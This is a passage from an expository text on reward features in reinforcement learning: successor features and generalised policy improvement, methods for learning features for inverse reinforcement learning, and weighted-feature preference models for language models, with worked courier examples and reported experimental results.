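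Suppose there are $d$ underlying features and $D$ base tasks, and each task's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Put the weights for each task in a row of a $D\times d$ matrix $W$, so that

$$r = W\phi,$$

where $r$ is now the list of the $D$ base rewards. If $W$ has full column rank, meaning that $d$ of the tasks have linearly independent weights, then $W^\top W$ has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by $W^\top$ and then by this inverse gives

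$$\phi = (W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top r = W^\dagger r,$$

where $W^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$. Any reward that is a weighted sum of the features is then also a weighted sum of the base rewards:

$$w\cdot\phi = w^\top W^\dagger r = w'\cdot r, \qquad\text{with } w' = (W^\dagger)^\top w.$$

Replacing the features with the base rewards therefore loses nothing, and the agent never needs to know $\phi$ or $W$.

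For a small case, let $r_1 = \phi_1+\phi_2$ and $r_2 = \phi_1-\phi_2$. Adding and subtracting these gives $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(r_1+r_2)$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(r_1-r_2)$. The reward $3\phi_1+\phi_2$ is then

$$\tfrac32(r_1+r_2)+\tfrac12(r_1-r_2) = 2r_1+r_2.$$

With parcels and close passes as the features, route A has 4 parcels and 2 close passes, so $r_1$ is 6 and $r_2$ is 2. Both formulas give the route a utility of 14.

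When base rewards serve as features, the $j$th successor feature of policy $i$ is the value of that policy on base task $j$, which standard reinforcement learning can estimate. Training is also more stable because observed base rewards don't change as the agent learns. An agent that learns features and successor features together has to estimate totals of features that keep changing, using data from policies that depend on those totals. Barreto and colleagues found this unstable in practice. However, using base rewards requires one feature per base task, whereas an agent that learned features separately could use 20 tasks to estimate three features.

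### Too few base tasks, or too similar

If the only base task is $r_1 = \phi_1+\phi_2$, its totals on routes A, B and C are 6, 3 and 1. As with the badly merged score of parcels and close passes, no weight describes a courier who prefers route B. Adding the base task $2\phi_1+2\phi_2$ doesn't help, because its reward is $r_1$ doubled, so the agent has two features but can still express only one dimension of preferences.

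Having too many base tasks does less harm than having too few. If the observer adds $r_3 = \phi_1$ to the original pair, the span stays the same because $r_3 = \tfrac12(r_1+r_2)$. However, the observer can't tell from behaviour how to divide the weight between $r_3$ and the other two.

Base tasks whose rewards are almost linearly dependent can amplify errors in the reward estimates. Suppose $r_1 = \phi_1+\phi_2$ and $r_2 = \phi_1+0.9\phi_2$. These are independent, so they can express the courier's reward $\phi_1-\phi_2$, but only as $20r_2-19r_1$. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of $r_1$ then becomes an error of 1.9 in the combined reward. With the first pair, where $r_2$ was $\phi_1-\phi_2$, the weight on $r_1$ is zero, so the same error has no effect. An observer with uncertain estimates therefore needs base tasks that differ substantially.

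### How much performance the agent can lose

Even if the new reward $r$ lies outside the span, Barreto and colleagues can bound the loss. Let $\bar r$ be a reward in the span that is close to $r$, and suppose that the agent uses GPI with the values of its old policies under $\bar r$. Let $Q^*$ be the best possible values under $r$ and $Q^\pi$ the values of the GPI policy. Then

$$\|Q^*-Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r-\bar r\|_\infty + \min_j\|\bar r-r_j\|_\infty + \epsilon\Big),$$

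where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute difference over all states and actions.

The first term in brackets is the representation error. As in the apprentice's guarantee, it counts twice because it can affect both the best possible value and the value of the agent's own policy. The second term is the distance from $\bar r$ to the nearest base task for which the agent has an optimal policy. The third, $\epsilon$, is the largest error in the estimated values of the old policies.

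The second term may be large even when the first is zero. Take the target $3\phi_1+\phi_2 = 2r_1+r_2$, with features between 0 and 1, exact value estimates and $\gamma=0.9$. The nearest base reward is $r_1$, which differs from the target by up to 2, so the bound is $20\times2 = 40$. No reward here exceeds 4 per step, so 40 is also the most that any policy could earn, and the bound is uninformative. (Doubling $r_1$ leaves its best policy unchanged and brings it within 1 of the target, which lowers the bound to 20.)

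A weighted sum can therefore describe a new task exactly without the agent having a good policy for it. In an extreme example from Barreto and colleagues, every base task has only negative rewards, so standing still is always optimal. The base rewards have the same span as their positive versions, but an agent that has only learned to stand still is unlikely to do well when collecting things becomes rewarding. They leave open how to choose a "behavioural basis", meaning a set of base tasks whose policies combine well.

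### Collecting objects in a 3D room

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated room of 13 by 13 units. The room contained five televisions, five balls, five hats and five balloons. The agent saw the room only through 84 × 84-pixel images from its own position. It picked up any object it touched, and another of the same type appeared somewhere else. An episode lasted one minute.

The rewards for the four types defined a task. The four base tasks each rewarded one type and ignored the rest. For every base task, the agent learned a policy and a network approximation of the task's reward, which it used as a feature. Barreto and colleagues then tried nine new tasks, with rewards that were all positive, all negative or mixed, and repeated the runs ten times.

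One version of the agent used only GPI with the old policies, so it only had to learn four weights, by regression on the rewards it received. It found very good policies almost immediately, in an environment that takes hundreds of millions of steps to solve from scratch. The comparison agents learned each new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, and in some tasks they eventually matched or outperformed it. A second version, which also trained a new policy on each task and added it to the policies that GPI compared, outperformed the other agents in almost all tasks.

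When all the rewards were positive, the two versions performed about equally well. With negative rewards, the second version eventually did better, and GPI increasingly chose the new policy. This makes sense because none of the base tasks had given the agent a reason to avoid anything.

Barreto and colleagues also used four linearly dependent base tasks, with rewards of (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,0). Their span includes only rewards that give the third and fourth types equal weight. If one type is worth 1 and the other −1, the closest reward in the span gives zero for both. Performance fell in some tasks, but usually not by much. This was a fairly mild test, since the span still had three of the four dimensions. With the original base tasks, every new reward was exactly a weighted sum of old ones, which an observer of real behaviour can't assume.

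### A task that the base rewards leave out

In *A Case for Representation-Based Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Bagot, Mets and colleagues argue that relying on base rewards makes an agent inflexible. Their example has red, green and blue boxes, and the base tasks reward reaching red or green ones. No weighted sum of those rewards describes the task of reaching a blue box. A network that learns to reconstruct what the agent sees has to encode blue boxes too, so its features might describe the new task.

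A test of this approach used a simulated robot arm with two joints. In each of the five base tasks, the arm had to reach a different point. One agent used the five rewards as its features. The other learned 32 features by training a network to predict the five rewards, reconstruct the arm's state and predict its next state. One set of eight new tasks had new points to reach, and another set of eight rewarded moving the joints quickly or slowly.

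The two agents did equally well on the new points. On the speed tasks, the agent with base rewards failed, while the agent with learned features performed strongly. Both had policies for the same base tasks, so the difference came mainly from the features. Having more features doesn't seem to explain the gap, since cutting the learned features from 32 to 8 barely changed the results.

The test suited the learned features, though, because the arm's state is only four numbers (two angles and two speeds), so a network that reconstructs the state has to keep the speeds. An agent that sees a whole street has far more to encode, and its features may leave out a detail that a later task depends on. Learning the features also took some care, because the agent performed poorly even on the base tasks when Bagot and colleagues let errors in the successor features alter the features themselves.

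An observer could have corrected the base rewards by adding one task for each joint's speed, but would have had to expect that speed would matter, as with any hand-chosen feature.

### Learning shared features from many demonstrators

When an observer sees demonstrations instead of rewards, it can no longer find the weights by regression, but earlier tasks can still help. *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Tanwani and Billard that starts the search for a new expert's reward from rewards it has already learned. *Learning a Prior over Intent* (2018) uses demonstrations of earlier tasks to initialize a neural network that represents the new reward. Neither method restricts the new reward to a weighted sum of old ones.

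Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, do use a weighted sum, but they learn its features from demonstrations. They assume that many agents act in the same environment, with different goals and unknown rewards. All the agents share the features, and each has its own weights and successor features. Their method, inverse temporal difference learning, alternates between two steps:

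1. Adjust each agent's weights $w^k$ and successor features $\psi^k$ so that its observed actions are likely, if it chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{w^k\cdot\psi^k(s,a)}$.
2. Adjust the shared features and the successor features so that $\phi(s,a) \approx \psi^k(s,a) - \gamma\,\psi^k(s',a')$ on every observed step, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action.

The second step uses the fact that a feature's current value equals its total from now on minus its discounted total from the next step on. The mouse's totals are 1 and 9 as it leaves the left room, and 0 and 10 once it is in the right room. Subtracting gives $1-0.9\times0 = 1$ and $9-0.9\times10 = 0$, the correct features for the left room.

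Sharing features doesn't remove the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Filos and colleagues prove that the method finds features that explain the demonstrations, but only up to potential shaping. They tested the inferred rewards by training a new agent on them and dividing its score by that of an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL, a rival method that also learns a reward, and two methods that copy behaviour directly gave these results:

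| Method | Roundabout driving | Coin collecting | Fruit-collecting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (copies actions) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| SQIL (copies actions) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| GAIL | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Inverse temporal difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The three rival methods also received labels showing which task each demonstration came from. The new method clearly performed best on the roundabout, though each figure is an average of only three runs. In the fruit game, no method reached 40% of the score available with the true reward.

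The full PsiPhi method adds an agent that receives its own rewards. The agent uses them to improve the shared features, and applies GPI to the demonstrators' successor features as well as its own. On the roundabout, experience with known rewards raised its accuracy at predicting other drivers' actions in new recordings from about 80% to 95%. So an agent's own rewards can help it predict other agents, even ones with different goals.

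In the coin-collecting world, the learned features corresponded roughly to red, green and yellow coins. After one episode with a new combination of rewards for red and green coins, the agent fitted new weights and reached the maximum score, while SQIL needed up to 100 episodes. The agent did worse before that episode, particularly when both colours had become bad, because it didn't yet know the new weights.

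### BASIS

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) gets its features from the observer's earlier tasks. Its method, BASIS, begins with ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards. A network learns features that all the tasks share and, for each task, a weight vector that reproduces that task's reward. BASIS then freezes the features and uses demonstrations of a new goal to infer that goal's weights.

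The known rewards give BASIS an advantage over learning from demonstrations alone, because the features have to reproduce rewards that the agent received. BASIS could accurately infer a new reward from fewer than 100 demonstrated trajectories. That is still many more than the two scored routes that determined both of the courier's weights. BASIS needs more because a new demonstrator follows a new policy, so it has to learn that demonstrator's successor features as well as the weights.

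Suppose a program of this kind learns 64 features from three earlier tasks. If the features reproduce the earlier rewards exactly, their span includes all those rewards and usually much more. Fitting three rewards tests at most three combinations of the 64 features. The network and its training determine what the other combinations represent, so the features may or may not be able to express a goal outside the span of the earlier rewards. An observer who used the three rewards directly would have only three weights to infer, which is preferable if demonstrations are scarce and the new goal is a mixture of the old ones.

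### Which methods use the rewards themselves

| Method | Where the features come from | How it finds weights for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | The base rewards, or a network's approximations of them | From observed rewards |
| Bagot and colleagues | Learned by predicting base rewards and the arm's states | From observed rewards |
| Filos and colleagues | Learned from demonstrations and the agent's own rewards | From demonstrations or observed rewards |
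| Abdulhai and colleagues | Learned from the rewards of earlier tasks | From demonstrations |

More recent work mostly learns the features too. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) describes models that learn a policy in advance for every reward in the span of a set of features. Such a model can find the weights for a new reward by linear regression, as *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and use the matching policy immediately. A popular variant, the forward-backward representation, learns to predict which states a policy will visit instead of starting from fixed features. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this representation can in theory represent any reward. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) cites an extension of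 it that learns from expert data.

An observer could still use base rewards directly to interpret demonstrations. With $r_1$ as parcels plus close passes and $r_2$ as parcels minus close passes, the maximum entropy fit to the courier's 200 days gives weights of 0 and 1. The predictions are the same as before, and the courier appears to have no interest in the first task. But if the second base task had rewarded parcels alone, the courier's reward would be $2r_2-r_1$, giving the first task a weight of −1. The courier's preferences are the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from a base task's weight how much the demonstrator likes that task without looking at the other base tasks.

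## Learning the features instead of choosing them

An observer may have neither a good list of features nor rewards from earlier tasks. Demonstrations alone can't identify the right features, because many rewards built on irrelevant features also fit the demonstrations perfectly. A method that finds features therefore needs another source of information, such as a set of simple components, a statistical test, a model of the demonstrator's policy, or a person who can explain what is missing.

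### Building features from simple components

To describe the courier who fears dismissal, the observer had to think of the right combination of parcels and close passes in advance. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, a method that searches for such combinations automatically. The observer supplies demonstrations and a large collection of component features, such as "fewer than two parcels today" and "at least one close pass". FIRL joins components with a logical "and" where this helps explain the demonstrator's policy, and returns the new features and a reward function.

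Even 24 yes-or-no components have almost 17 million possible combinations, so the program builds only those that seem relevant to the behaviour. The features it builds can be reused in any environment with the same components. An observer in another town could use the dismissal feature immediately, as long as someone there counts parcels and close passes.

FIRL can only combine the components it is given, so if nobody lists hills, no combination will include them. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) write in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that FIRL works well with a finite set of states but doesn't suit continuous ones, and that the reward must have the form of logical conjunctions. FIRL also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, so if the courier takes route A by mistake on a wet Tuesday, FIRL might build a feature for wet Tuesdays.

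### Selecting from a long list

Another option is to generate a long list of features by formula and then shorten it. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with every state variable, its square and its product with every other variable. A state with 4 variables has 14 candidates, and one with 27 has 405. The list always contains both $v$ and $v^2$, so a weighted sum of its features can describe the driver who prefers 50 km/h even if nobody thought of that preference. An apprentice that matches the demonstrator's expected value for every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the demonstrator's states.

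The program shortens the list using the maximum entropy model, in which a feature that matters should help predict a trajectory's log-probability. It estimates how common each state is in the demonstrations and multiplies these estimates along each trajectory to estimate the trajectory's probability. It then ranks the candidate features by how strongly each one's total over a trajectory correlates with the logarithm of that estimate, keeps the best, and fits their weights by maximum entropy.

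Baimukashev and colleagues tested this on three standard control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a certain height. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, and the observer had 100 or 200 of their trajectories for each task. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, where higher is better:

| Features | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link arm |
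|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Automatic selection | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Only automatic selection did reasonably well on all three tasks, although its arm took almost twice as many steps as the benchmark to reach the target height. The full list scored about the same as the shortened one except on the cart and pole, where shortening it made a large difference. The hand-picked features failed on two tasks despite repeated attempts to improve them. This shows that the right features aren't obvious even in simple problems, though someone else might have picked better ones.

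The ranking can go wrong because it tests each feature separately. Over the courier's 200 days, the log-probability of the day's route correlates at −0.50 with close passes but only 0.28 with parcels. Yet the two features have weights of equal size, and together they predict the log-probability almost exactly. Because they tend to rise together, each partly masks the other's effect. An observer who kept only the top-ranked feature would drop parcels.

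### Deriving features from the demonstrator's policy

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), don't need a list of candidates. The observer instead chooses a formula for the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, and fits it to the demonstrator's actions. If the fitted policy is the best one that the formula allows, a small change in any parameter can't raise its expected utility. This gives one equation for each parameter:

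$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_j}\,Q(s,a) = 0.$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected utility of doing so. The observer can estimate everything except $Q$ from the demonstrations, and standard linear algebra gives a set of functions whose weighted sums make up all the solutions for $Q$. The program turns these functions into reward features by subtracting the policy's average value in each state from the value of each action there. This is a form of potential shaping, so the demonstrator's policy remains optimal. The program then picks the weighted sum that most heavily penalises any departure from the demonstrator's parameters.

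The observer no longer chooses features, but the choice of policy formula has a similar effect. Suppose the formula for the courier's 200 days has one parameter that moves days between routes A and B and leaves C's share at 9%. The equation then requires A and B to be equally good, while C may be better or worse. If the observer adds a parameter that moves days between B and C, all three routes must be equally good, and the result is again that the courier has no preferences. Metelli and colleagues warn that a formula with many parameters can overfit, since the reward then has to explain every detail of the policy, including lapses.

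In a thesis with the same title, Metelli (2017) reports that agents learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. This is plausible because the recovered reward scores each action by its long-term value, so an agent doesn't have to wait for distant rewards. But long-term values depend on the demonstrator's environment. If roadworks close a street, a reward that favours turning towards it could mislead the apprentice. The features are also hard to interpret, because they are solutions to equations and have no names.

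### Teaching a robot one missing feature

Bobu and colleagues argue that demonstrations are a poor way to teach features, because each one mixes information about which features matter with how to trade them off. In their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a person teaches each feature directly by giving feature traces. A feature trace is a movement that starts where the feature's value is highest and ends where it is lowest, without the value rising in between. To teach a robot arm what "over the laptop" means, the person holds the arm above the laptop and then moves it away, repeating this in several directions and from several heights.

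A neural network $\phi$ learns the feature by predicting which of two states in a trace came first:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

Training raises this probability for every pair in which $s$ came before $s'$. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one of the experiments, contains 465 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. Training also pushes the network to give all the starting states one value and all the end states another, so that different traces share one scale. If a trace can't cover the whole range of the feature, the person can give the percentages of that range at which it starts and ends.

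The robot decides when to ask for traces by estimating reliability, as in the coffee-cup experiments. If someone's push on the arm would be an inefficient way to change any feature the robot knows, the robot infers that a feature is missing. After learning the new feature, it uses the same push to estimate that feature's weight. But if a known feature happens to explain the push well, the robot won't ask for traces.

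An expert first taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. Bobu and colleagues compared the learned features with the intended ones in 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to learn distance from the table or the laptop. A more complex feature, which penalised moving the arm above or between two objects, needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. Training on both positions and orientations worked badly because of accidental correlations, so the researchers gave the network only one or the other for each feature.

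They then asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features, with ten traces per feature. Because of the pandemic, participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. The features participants taught were far more accurate than an untrained network and not significantly worse than an expert's, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers also told participants which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out which features a robot is missing.

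Bobu and colleagues tested whether taught features lead to better rewards by comparing FERL with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy. In one set of tests, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested. It was still closer when FERL learned the missing feature from the novices' traces, even though the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

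In the other tests, the robot started with no features. FERL used up to ten traces and one demonstration for each feature in the true reward, while the network had up to ten demonstrations per feature. With features taught by an expert, FERL did better than the network on rewards that combined two or three features. On a reward that depended only on distance from the table, the network also did well once it had enough data. With features taught by the novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. The network had an advantage in this comparison because it again had expert data from the real arm, but the result also shows that a weighted sum of inaccurate features may be no better than having no features.

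Some features are hard to teach this way. A person may want the robot's movements to feel comfortable but not know how to demonstrate a gradual loss of comfort. Traces are also awkward for strict limits, where the feature changes abruptly.

### Rewards that aren't weighted sums

The observer can also keep the features and drop the assumption that their effects add up. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), assume only that states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that expresses this assumption. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer takes the covariance between the rewards of states $i$ and $j$ to be

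$$k(x_i,x_j) = \beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_m \lambda_m\,(x_{im}-x_{jm})^2\Big),$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of feature $m$ in state $i$, $\beta$ sets how much rewards vary overall, and $\lambda_m$ is the feature's relevance. If parcels have a relevance of 1, the rewards of two states that differ only by one parcel have a correlation of 0.61. For states that differ by three parcels it is 0.01, so the reward of one is hardly any evidence about the other. If parcels have a relevance of zero, they make no difference to the reward. The program looks for the rewards and relevances that best explain the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, with a penalty for complicated functions.

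The main test used 32 × 32 grids with coloured objects. The true reward was positive in cells within three steps of colour 1 and two steps of colour 2, negative in other cells within three steps of colour 1, and zero elsewhere. Being near colour 1 was therefore good or bad depending on the distance to colour 2, which no single weight on distance can express. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned rewards produced policies as good as those from the true reward. They also worked well on new grids with the objects in different places.

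Levine and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of people in a driving simulator, whose task was to drive fast except near police cars. The Gaussian process correctly penalised speeding near the police, which neither FIRL nor a maximum entropy fit with a weighted sum captured accurately. Both tests used rewards that depend on combinations of features, so they show what a weighted sum can miss but don't measure how often real preferences have this form.

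The method still relies on features that somebody chose, here the distances to objects of each colour. A high relevance shows that the reward changes with a feature, but not whether it rises or falls, which may differ from place to place. The fitting procedure can also stop at a local optimum, so the program restarts it several times.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a neural network that can learn a reward without any features. A person teaches a robot arm by guiding it, correcting it or ranking its movements. The program makes small changes to the movements the person showed, and trains the network to score the originals above the altered versions. Mehta and Losey found that this was more accurate than existing methods, particularly when people taught the robot something new or unexpected.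 If the robot has features, the network can take them as extra inputs, and a weighted sum of them is then one of the many functions it can learn.

The drawback is that the network can fit the same movements in many ways. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop also fits a preference for curved movements or for keeping the cup upright. A lot of data doesn't always solve this, since the robot that learned to spin its arm did so after more than 52,000 comparisons.

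### A neural reward for altruism

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines hand-chosen features with a neural reward. It tests whether a program could learn how altruistic a group of people is by watching them play a game. The players were 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. In a version of the video game Overcooked, each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver onion soups for points. The player could also put onions on a bridge for a second cook, who had to walk further to get onions. Helping took time and earned the player nothing. The players didn't know that a program controlled the second cook.

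In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a great deal. It may also not be entirely cultural, because women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues mention gender as another influence on how players behaved.

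The players then swapped sides for a round and later returned to the easier kitchen. Those who had received help in between shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others hardly changed. A reward learned from the first round therefore describes how people behaved before anyone had helped them, and it may soon become inaccurate.

Oliveira and colleagues took 2,958 short recordings from the first round. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or, in 476 cases, on the bridge. They described each moment with 18 numbers, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether there was an onion on the bridge. They fed these numbers into a network with 200 hidden units, which they trained with a neural version of maximum entropy IRL. They trained one reward on each group's recordings, one on only the recordings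 with sharing, and one on only those without.

A weighted sum of these inputs would have 18 weights, but the network has about 4,000 parameters, and the effect of each input depends on the others. This can happen even with a single hidden unit. Let $x_1$ be 1 if there is an onion on the bridge, let $x_2$ be 1 if the other cook is holding one, and let the reward be $g(x_1+x_2-1)$. The function $g$, which Oliveira and colleagues also use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns any other number $z$ into $e^z-1$. An onion on the bridge then adds 0.63 to the reward if the other cook's hands are empty and 1 if the other cook is holding an onion, so no single weight describes its effect on the reward.

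To compare the two rewards, Oliveira and colleagues divided the average reward per step when players shared an onion by the average when they cooked with it. This ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino players, in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. No people played in the new layouts, so the test doesn't show that the rewards predict human behaviour there.

The feature for the other cook having an onion had a scaled value of 0.27 in the Latino reward and 0.08 in the White reward, compared with 1 for onions in the player's own pot. These values summarise the network's output but can't replace the network.

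Oliveira and colleagues nevertheless used them as weights in a different game, where an agent repeatedly chose to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. They manually replaced the feature "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". The new reward was a weighted sum of these features, with an extra penalty for running out of money. The agent with the Latino values donated more often, as one would expect from its larger weight on the other agent having money. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether Latino and White participants differ in this way when they play the donation game themselves.

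### The case for hand-chosen features

These methods differ in the data they use, how far their rewards carry over to new settings, and how easily a person can interpret the result:

| Method | Data | New settings | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRL | Demonstrations by an optimal agent, and component features | Any with the same components | Logical combinations of named components |
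| Baimukashev and colleagues | 100 to 200 demonstrations per task | Tested only from new starting positions | A weight for each selected term |
| Metelli and colleagues | Demonstrations and a policy formula | Rewards depend on the old environment | Very little, as the features have no names |
| FERL | About ten traces and one demonstration per feature | New arm positions | A weight for each taught feature |
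| Gaussian process | 16 short demonstrations on the grids | New grids | The relevance of each feature |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 2,958 short recordings | Six new kitchens, without human players | Summaries of the network's output |

Hand-chosen features do well on all three counts if the list is good. The observer has only a few weights to learn, so it can learn them from a small amount of varied behaviour. A feature such as parcels also means the same thing in every town, whereas a learned feature may be wrong in places unlike its training data. Finally, people can question the list. A courier who reads that the reward depends on parcels and close passes can object that it ignores hills, but would have trouble finding that omission in a network with 200 hidden units.

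An observer who gives up hand-chosen features still has to choose the components for FIRL, the policy formula for Metelli and colleagues' method, the distances for the Gaussian process, or the inputs for FERL. These choices can distort a reward just as omitting a feature can, but they are harder to notice because they don't appear in a list of weights.

Hand-chosen features are hardest to justify when nobody knows which features to include, as with the cart and pole. When people know most of the features that matter, the best-supported approach is to start with those and add the missing ones. FERL's advantage was most reliable when the robot had two features and needed one more, and it disappeared when novices had to teach every feature from scratch.

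A language model could also help list the features. In some of the robot tests by Cao and colleagues, a language model wrote the initial reward function, and an observer could ask one what a courier might care about. It might well suggest hills, rain and busy crossings, but the observer would still need to see varied enough behaviour to learn their weights.

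## Weighted reward features in language models

People can usually recognise the better of two responses from a language model, but they can't write down a reward function for good responses. Developers therefore ask people to choose between two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to give the preferred one the higher score. They can then train the language model to produce responses that score well (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score.

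An ordinary reward model returns a single number with no explanation. If that number is a weighted sum of features, developers can read the weights and can learn a new person's weights from a few of that person's choices.

### From a choice to the weights

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

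$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The maximum entropy model gives the same formula when there are only two options. The courier's routes A and B have utilities of 2 and 3, so if only these two are open, the courier takes B with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%.

Now let $r = w\cdot\phi$, and let $\Delta$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The probability of the choice is then $\sigma(w\cdot\Delta)$. Finding the weights that make the observed choices most likely is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature differences as inputs and no constant term. Each choice contributes

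$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta) = \big(1-\sigma(w\cdot\Delta)\big)\,\Delta$$

to the gradient, so a choice that the weights already predict with confidence hardly changes them. Anything that the two responses have in common cancels out, just as the bridge did when every route crossed it.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, give the feature values for a real pair of responses. The prompt asked what one can create with Java programming. One response explained that Java is for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other was the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, scored both for detail and factuality. The scores are in standard deviations from the average response:

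| Feature | Explanation | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |

The contributions add up to 0.655, and $\sigma(0.655)$ is 0.66, so the explanation has a 66% chance of being preferred, based on these two features alone. If a person prefers it, the gradient is 0.34 times the differences, or (0.34, 0.77). Adding 0.1 times the gradient raises the weights to about 0.27 and 0.26. The weight on factuality grows more because the responses differ more in factuality, although the person may have chosen for some other reason.

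If this were the only comparison, the weights would grow without limit, as they did when the courier took route B every day. Go and colleagues penalize large weights to prevent this.

### Choices are not demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense learns from demonstrations rather than from such choices. A demonstrator chooses among everything it could have done, so the observer has to model a choice among all those alternatives. If a person wrote an answer of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000, a maximum entropy fit to that demonstration would have to consider more than $10^{45}$ alternatives. When a person compares two responses, the developer has to score only those two, and the person needn't have written either.

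The language-model methods below learn from comparisons, and one also learns from ratings, so "preference-based reward learning" is a more accurate name for them than "inverse reinforcement learning". Roboticists had earlier learned linear rewards from comparisons. For example, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes work that used choices between pairs of driving trajectories to learn the relative importance of avoiding collisions and keeping speed.

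A person's own writing and their choices between responses can inform the same weights. Mehta and Losey describe the standard approach for robots with known features, which starts from a prior over the weights and uses separate likelihoods for demonstrations, corrections and preferences. If the three kinds of data are independent given the weights, the robot can multiply the likelihoods. A developer could do the same with writing and choices, but would need a different model of the mistakes people make in each.

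### Scores for named attributes

Go and colleagues started with 13 attributes they expected people to care about, such as readability, relevance and bias. A language model scored each response on each attribute. They added the response's length as a further feature and found the weights with logistic regression. Their data were 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets.

With so few weights, the result depends little on which comparisons are in the training data. Go and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of comparisons, used one to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and scored that response with the other. The two models' scores stayed much closer than those of two ordinary reward models. Somewhat more than 500 comparisons were enough for this consistency.

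They also used each method to pick the best of 16 responses, and asked another language model, Claude 2, whether it preferred this response to a random one from the same set:

| Method | Preferred, first dataset | Preferred, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Attributes scored by Flan-T5 | 74% | 58% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 | 59% | 56% |

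The fair comparison is between the second and third rows because they use the same underlying model. The attributes clearly helped on the first dataset, but on the second the difference was within the margin of error. Claude 2 did the judging instead of humans, whose preferences may differ.

The feature names make the weights easier to read, but they may not describe what the scores measure. The response "Robots" scored −0.57 for factuality, although people do program robots in Java. Another response attributed the Mona Lisa to an eighteenth-century painter named Gian Lorenzo da Sica and got an above-average score of 0.28. A positive weight on factuality therefore rewards whatever led GPT-3.5 to give a high score, which is only partly accuracy.

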